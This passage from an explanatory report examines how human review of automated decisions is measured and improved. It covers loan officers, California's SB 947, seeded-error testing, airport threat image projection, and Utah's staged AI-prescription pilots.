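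Most American lenders use software that recommends whether to make a loan. A loan officer usually considers the recommendation together with the applicant's finances, but some lenders have fully automated the decision for simple consumer loans. An officer may still guide the applicant through the process in those cases, so the job can survive even when nobody needs the officer to review the decision.

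The government counted 301,400 loan officer jobs in 2024, according to Singulariki, a website that republishes the data, and 283,000 in 2025, a drop of 6%. The earlier forecast was for growth to 306,500 jobs by 2034, but the new one is for only 286,000 in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for credit to support employment, but it also expects bank branch closures and more productive technology to slow job growth.

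Two years of data are too few to establish a trend, and revisions could account for part of the drop. Mortgage lending also rises and falls with interest rates, so lenders can need fewer officers in a bad year even if their software has not changed. The figures count everyone in the occupation, including people who mainly sell loans, so they don't measure how many officers spend their time checking automated decisions or how many keep their jobs because of a review rule.

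### Union support for California's SB 947

A group that campaigns for human review may want to protect jobs, prevent errors or both, but its motive does not determine what the rule will do. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), for example, was the main sponsor of California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026.

From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds misleading, according to *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) on the blog SmarterArticles. Workers cannot sue under the Act, and only the labour commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, according to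 *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

The unions were open about wanting to protect jobs. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, called the signing of SB 947 and related bills a win against "AI taking over our jobs and workplaces". Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* that union leaders had also told Newsom that his decisions on a group of AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president.

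But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) also sets out the backers' safety argument for the bill. AI cameras in one company's delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost some of them a bonus. A reviewer who watched the video could have corrected the mistake. The backers also cited a survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those managers let it make final decisions without human input.

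Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill's compliance costs and litigation risk. They also argued that it would discourage development of tools that could reduce bias in employers' decisions. Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, partly because it required notices even for harmless tools.

SB 947 will probably create very few reviewing jobs. If an employer with 10,000 workers relies on software in 500 disciplinary cases a year and spends three hours investigating each, it needs 1,500 hours, less than one full-time job. The Act may save some workers from wrongful dismissal, but it does not appear to stop managers from replacing a whole department with software.

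Other California laws from the same month reserve jobs for people much more directly than SB 947 does. One bars California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and another requires public school employees to be people. A union that only wanted to preserve jobs would get more from laws like these.

### How to isolate the effect of a rule on jobs

To measure how many jobs a review rule preserves, researchers would have to compare similar employers using the same kind of software, with and without the rule, before and after it takes effect. Colorado's new right to a human review of loan refusals could provide such a comparison from January 2027. Suppose lenders in Colorado go from 100 to 95 loan officers per million applications, while similar lenders in other states go from 100 to 85. If nothing else affected the two groups differently, the rule preserved ten jobs per million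 applications, even though staffing per application fell in Colorado too.

Breast screening could offer a clearer test of whether review rules preserve jobs. Some European programmes may start using software to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, while national guidelines prevent others from doing so. Researchers could compare how many radiologists each group employs, how many hours they spend on screening and how many cancers are found. They would have to allow for the possibility that programmes with the worst shortages of radiologists will adopt the software first.

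None of the employment figures for the three occupations comes from a comparison of this kind. Works in Progress lists legal and insurance rules among the causes of demand for radiologists but does not estimate how many jobs those rules account for. The layoffs at Covalen show that moderators can lose their jobs while a review rule is in force, but not how many more would have lost them without it.

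## How to test a review and what makes it better

A bank can find out whether its loan officers catch errors by giving them cases to which it already knows the right answer. It can't tell from the number of officers or their approval rate. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, and their results suggest the method works but makes the people tested look better than they are. The evidence on how to improve review is patchier, because researchers have tested some remedies in trials while others rest mainly on official guidance.

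### Planting known errors

To measure its officers' catch rate with seeded errors, a bank could proceed as follows.

1. Collect mistakes the model really made, which complaints or audits later revealed, and change names and other details so that nobody recognises the files.
2. Add cases that the model decided correctly, because an officer who overrides everything would catch every planted error.
3. Mix both kinds into the ordinary queue at random. Tell officers that test cases exist, but not which ones they are.
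4. Intercept decisions on the test cases before they reach an applicant.
5. Count how many wrong outputs the officers replaced with the right answer, and how many right outputs they changed.

The number of errors to plant depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a catch rate *c* and a margin of error *m*, at 95% confidence, it is

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) ÷ m²

The bank doesn't know *c* in advance, so it can assume 50%, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 errors. If the officers catch 48 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. A margin of 5 points would take about 384 errors. Comparing two teams also takes more errors, because with 96 each, the margin on the difference between their catch rates is about 14 points.

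The reviewer in the earlier example, who spends 12 minutes on each of 700 cases a month, would need about 19 hours to review 96 planted errors. If planted errors made up 2% of the queue, the test would take seven months. At 10% it would take six weeks, but the reviewer would see errors more often than usual and might become more alert, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high.

Planted errors can also be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting errors in research papers, but the first 100 were so basic that the models found them with little trouble. The harder errors included deletions as well as inserted mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. A bank testing its reviewers could similarly remove a page from a bank statement instead of mistyping an income.

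A company that chooses its own test cases has a reason to choose easy ones, so a regulator should supply some of the cases or check how hard they are. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that policymakers measure the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers at AI developers. It cites a medical precedent in which laboratories must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions.

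### Checking approvals a second time

Seeded errors resemble mistakes that someone has already discovered. To look for unfamiliar ones, the bank can ask experienced officers to re-examine a random sample of cases where the first officer agreed with the model. They should have all the documents and plenty of time, but not see the model's output or the first decision. Mixing in some cases where the first officer overrode the model stops them from guessing what that officer did.

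If officers review 10,000 decisions and override 200, for example, the second reviewers might examine 500 of the 9,800 approvals and find 10 of them wrong. That 2% error rate implies 196 missed errors among all 9,800. If they also examine the 200 overrides and judge 120 right and 80 wrong, the officers caught 120 of 316 errors (38%) and wrongly overrode 80 of 9,684 correct decisions (0.8%). Because the estimate of missed errors rests on only 10 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 25% and 55%.

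Second reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly faulted 1% of the good approvals, about five of those 10 errors would not be errors. The bank could reduce this problem by having two people examine each case and discuss any disagreements.

Logs of review time and overrides are easier to collect, but they cannot measure what share of the machine's errors a reviewer catches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, recommends comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It treats someone who never overrides a fallible machine as not reviewing. That judgment is fair only after the reviewer has handled enough cases. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer has a 60% chance of finding nothing to change in 50 cases, but only a 5% chance in 300.

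The comparison also needs that error rate. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Like any approval rate, that figure means little unless we know how accurate the system is. An employer that assigns cases at random can at least use its logs to detect a problem, because an officer who overrides 0.2% of cases and a colleague who overrides 5% of similar ones can't both be right.

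A bank can also check its reviews of approved loans by looking at which loans later defaulted and whether the officer had overridden the model on them, though this takes months or years.

### What airports have learned

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without it. EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of these items.

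Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of data from a European airport where software inserted threat images into about 3% of bags. The data covered nearly 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners. When scores were below 90%, about 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance.

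A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for comparing groups. For decisions about one person, such as sending a screener for retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 items in six months. These figures aren't comparable with the 96 seeded errors above, which set the precision of a single catch rate, because reliability also depends on how much screeners differ from each other.

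The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding an item were almost half again as high for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on projected items. For an average screener, that would be a rise from 79% to about 85%. This is good evidence that planted cases measure a real skill, though it comes from one airport.

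However, projected items were easier to find than smuggled ones, and screeners' scores reached 90% in the last year and a half. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, since the airport was replacing as little as 10% of them a year. When most people score near the maximum, the test becomes worse at telling them apart. By the last six months, it took 189 items to reach a reliability of 0.7.

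Some pictures also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the item among loose belongings in a tray and 8% when the item was in a bag. Screeners might learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. A loan officer could likewise learn to spot test files if the bank always planted the same kind of typing error.

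The airport's software did not measure each screener's false alarms either, so a screener could have scored 100% by pressing the button for every bag. Buser and colleagues suggest using complete images prepared in advance, some with a threat and some without, so that airports could measure both missed threats and false alarms.

Test results are useful only if someone can analyse them. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks screeners' scores every month and retrains those who fall below a target, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. But GAO (2016) also found that airports had failed to send results to the national database in every year it examined, partly because of incompatible software. The missing data limited the TSA's ability to use the results to improve training.

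### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The table gives the most direct evidence for each remedy. Several of these studies appeared in earlier sections.

| Remedy | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate reviewers on selected cases | Randomised trial in Swedish breast screening | 44% fewer readings and no measurable rise in interval cancers, but AI marks also helped the readers |
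| Decide before seeing the output | Randomised trial with heart sounds | No protection against wrong advice |
| Give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing | Reasoning about incentives | Effect on catch rate unknown |
| Protect reviewers' time | Guidance and airport records | Detection fell after ten minutes under a high workload |
| Give real authority to override | Randomised experiment with trade credit | Lower credit risk, but only for firms with little public information |
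| Give feedback on results | Laboratory experiments | More targets found when people got feedback on planted ones |
| Improve the display | User studies | Faster detection, with no meaningful gain in accuracy |

Sending officers the cases with low confidence scores works only if the scores match the model's accuracy. About nine in ten of the decisions it rates as 90% certain should be right, both overall and for each group of applicants. Sargeant and colleagues note that this is rarely checked. If a model's scores are high for recent immigrants but its decisions about them are often wrong, their files will never reach an officer.

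The EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own decision first when a task is not urgent, partly to detect automation bias. This can be useful even if it does not improve decisions, as in the heart-sound trial. If an officer gets a seeded error right at first but wrong after seeing the machine's output, the output probably changed her mind. If both answers are wrong, she may need training or better information.

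The EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, working either after the first or independently. The benefit depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose the machine makes 300 errors in 10,000 decisions, and each reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of right decisions. One reviewer alone would correct 120 errors and create 97. With two reviewers whose judgements are unrelated, letting either override the machine would correct 192 errors but create 193. Requiring both to agree would correct only 48 but create just one, which leaves the fewest errors overall. In practice, reviewers often find the same cases difficult, which would bring both results closer to those of a single reviewer.

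Requiring reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the machine can make review worse, because an officer who has to write a paragraph to override and nothing to approve can save time by approving. The EDPS's guidance mentions asking for an explanation when a reviewer rejects an output. Asking for reasons in both cases removes the incentive to approve, but a one-minute note on each of 10,000 decisions would take 167 hours, more than the reviewer in the example has in a month. A bank could ask for reasons in a random sample of decisions and require the officer to cite a fact from the file that the machine's output did not mention.

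CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study of projected-threat data from airport screening, which suggests that both workload and long stretches of work affect detection. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Breast-screening readers in England did not show a similar decline in cancer detection, so an employer should measure its own staff's performance before copying the airport's schedule.

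Setting aside time for review also does little good if management targets push staff to rush. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

Reviewers can also lose their authority in practice. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had formal authority to change the category. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor should therefore check how many overrides managers later reverse and what happens to staff who override the algorithm.

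Feedback on planted errors shows reviewers what they missed. In the laboratory, this feedback helped mainly with similar targets, so the bank would have to keep varying its test cases.

A new display can make reviewers more confident without making them meaningfully more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Participants using an existing display missed small but important errors. A new one that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that judged the new display by speed or a staff survey, without measuring accuracy, would have considered it a clear success.

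### Why a target for overrides backfires

An employer worried about rubber stamps might require officers to override at least 5% of decisions. With 10,000 decisions, that means at least 500 overrides. If the machine made only 300 errors, even a perfect reviewer would have to change 200 correct decisions to meet the target. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors would have to change 380 correct decisions, which would raise the total number of errors from 300 to 560.

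Encouraging lenders' staff to disagree with an algorithm carries the same risk if nobody checks the disagreements. A target for the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch is better, but only with a limit on how often they override correct decisions.

### Testing the system before anyone relies on it

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on public agencies, which would have to justify an algorithm and win public approval before using it. An agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also need evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.

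An agency could gather the evidence by giving the same set of past cases to officials alone, to the algorithm alone and to officials who see the algorithm's output. In the earlier example, officials alone got 15% of cases wrong, while the algorithm and a reviewer together got 20% wrong. Under Green's proposal, the agency could not have justified buying the algorithm, even if the reviewer corrected many of its mistakes.

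The main weakness is that the evidence comes from before the system is in use. Officials who know they are in a trial may check carefully, then speed up once the backlog grows. The algorithm's accuracy may also fall as the population changes. Members of the public may struggle to judge a technical report, and those most affected may not take part. Green designed the process for government, so a private lender would need some other body to approve its plans.

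Making approval temporary would address some of these problems. Each renewal could require an agency to repeat its tests under normal working conditions. The EDPS describes a related proposal by Laux, which would limit the terms of people in oversight roles and require institutions to publish the results of tests of human oversight.

### Withdrawing review in stages

Utah is trying a different approach, in which physicians check an AI system less as it builds a track record. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in which its AI can issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), physicians' involvement will decrease in three stages.

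| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation |

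To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state.

A small first stage can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a trial of 100 patients would have a 90% chance of including no such case, and a trial of 500 would have a 61% chance. Acne is a sensible place to start because serious harm is unlikely, but a first stage of the same size would be much less reassuring for heart drugs.

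A more basic problem with the agreement target is that physicians could meet it by approving every prescription without looking, and the pilot would then move on to less review. The two physicians work independently, but the AI's prescription may influence both if they see it first. Planting some wrong prescriptions in the first stage would show whether the physicians agree because the AI is good or because they are not checking.

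The way a company counts agreement can also decide whether it passes. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second one reviewed the case. Counting a case as agreement if either physician approved it raised the figure to 97%. Nobody rechecked the approvals, so the second opinions could only raise the agreement rate. Under a 95% target like Nolla's, the system would pass only if the second opinions counted.

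These figures came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, an update in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits yet. A third pilot, for psychiatric prescription renewals by the company Legion, sets higher thresholds of more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

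In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot to stop immediately. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is a loss only if continuous review corrects more errors than it creates. Utah's agreement thresholds cannot show whether it does, because they do not measure how many errors the physicians catch or create.

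In Nolla's last stage, some mistakes would be hard to notice. If the AI treated 1,000 patients a month and got 1% of prescriptions wrong, the 10% sample would contain about one of the 10 errors. If the error rate doubled, the sample would contain about two, an increase that could easily be chance. Reviewing every reported side effect would help catch harmful drugs, but it would miss a patient whose rash only looked like acne and who stopped using the app.

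A programme that withdraws review also needs a rule for bringing it back, as Vara's monitoring of its mammography software is supposed to provide. It needs enough reviewers too. At five minutes per case, checking 10% of 1,000 monthly prescriptions takes about eight hours, and checking all of them takes 83. A company that kept only enough physicians for the sample could not return to full review without hiring more or making patients wait.
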